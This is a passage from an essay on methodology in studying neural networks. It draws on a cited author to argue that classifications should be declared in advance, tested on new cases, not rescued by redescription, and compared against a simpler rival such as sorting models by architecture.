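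Reynolds (2026) draws on Boyd and the philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi to argue that kinds are not simply whatever a researcher finds convenient. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, a paper on when the outputs of language models can be expected to track the truth, Reynolds writes, "Interests select the projective claim, not its truth." That is, a field's interests determine which similarities and which disturbances matter to it, but the world determines whether a classification that respects them supports induction.

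Reynolds adds the safeguard that researchers must declare the target, the task, the disturbance and what would count as failure before they see the results. If the prediction fails on new cases, they may revise the classification, narrow it for future use or give it up, but they may not defend it by redescribing the cases where the prediction failed.

Suppose the researcher had predicted that any network with a disc in its first layer would fail on nearly opposite numbers once she reduced it to a single circle. Model A fits this prediction, but Model B has a disc and does not have this weakness. She could narrow the prediction to networks with a disc and no multiplication in their attention. Model B would then no longer be a counterexample, but it would not support the narrower prediction either, because she chose the class to exclude it. She would have to train more networks to test the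 new prediction.

Reynolds also requires a classification to predict new cases better than a simpler rival chosen in advance. The obvious rival here is classification by architecture. Sorting Models A and B by attention type would have given the right answer for both without any search for discs.
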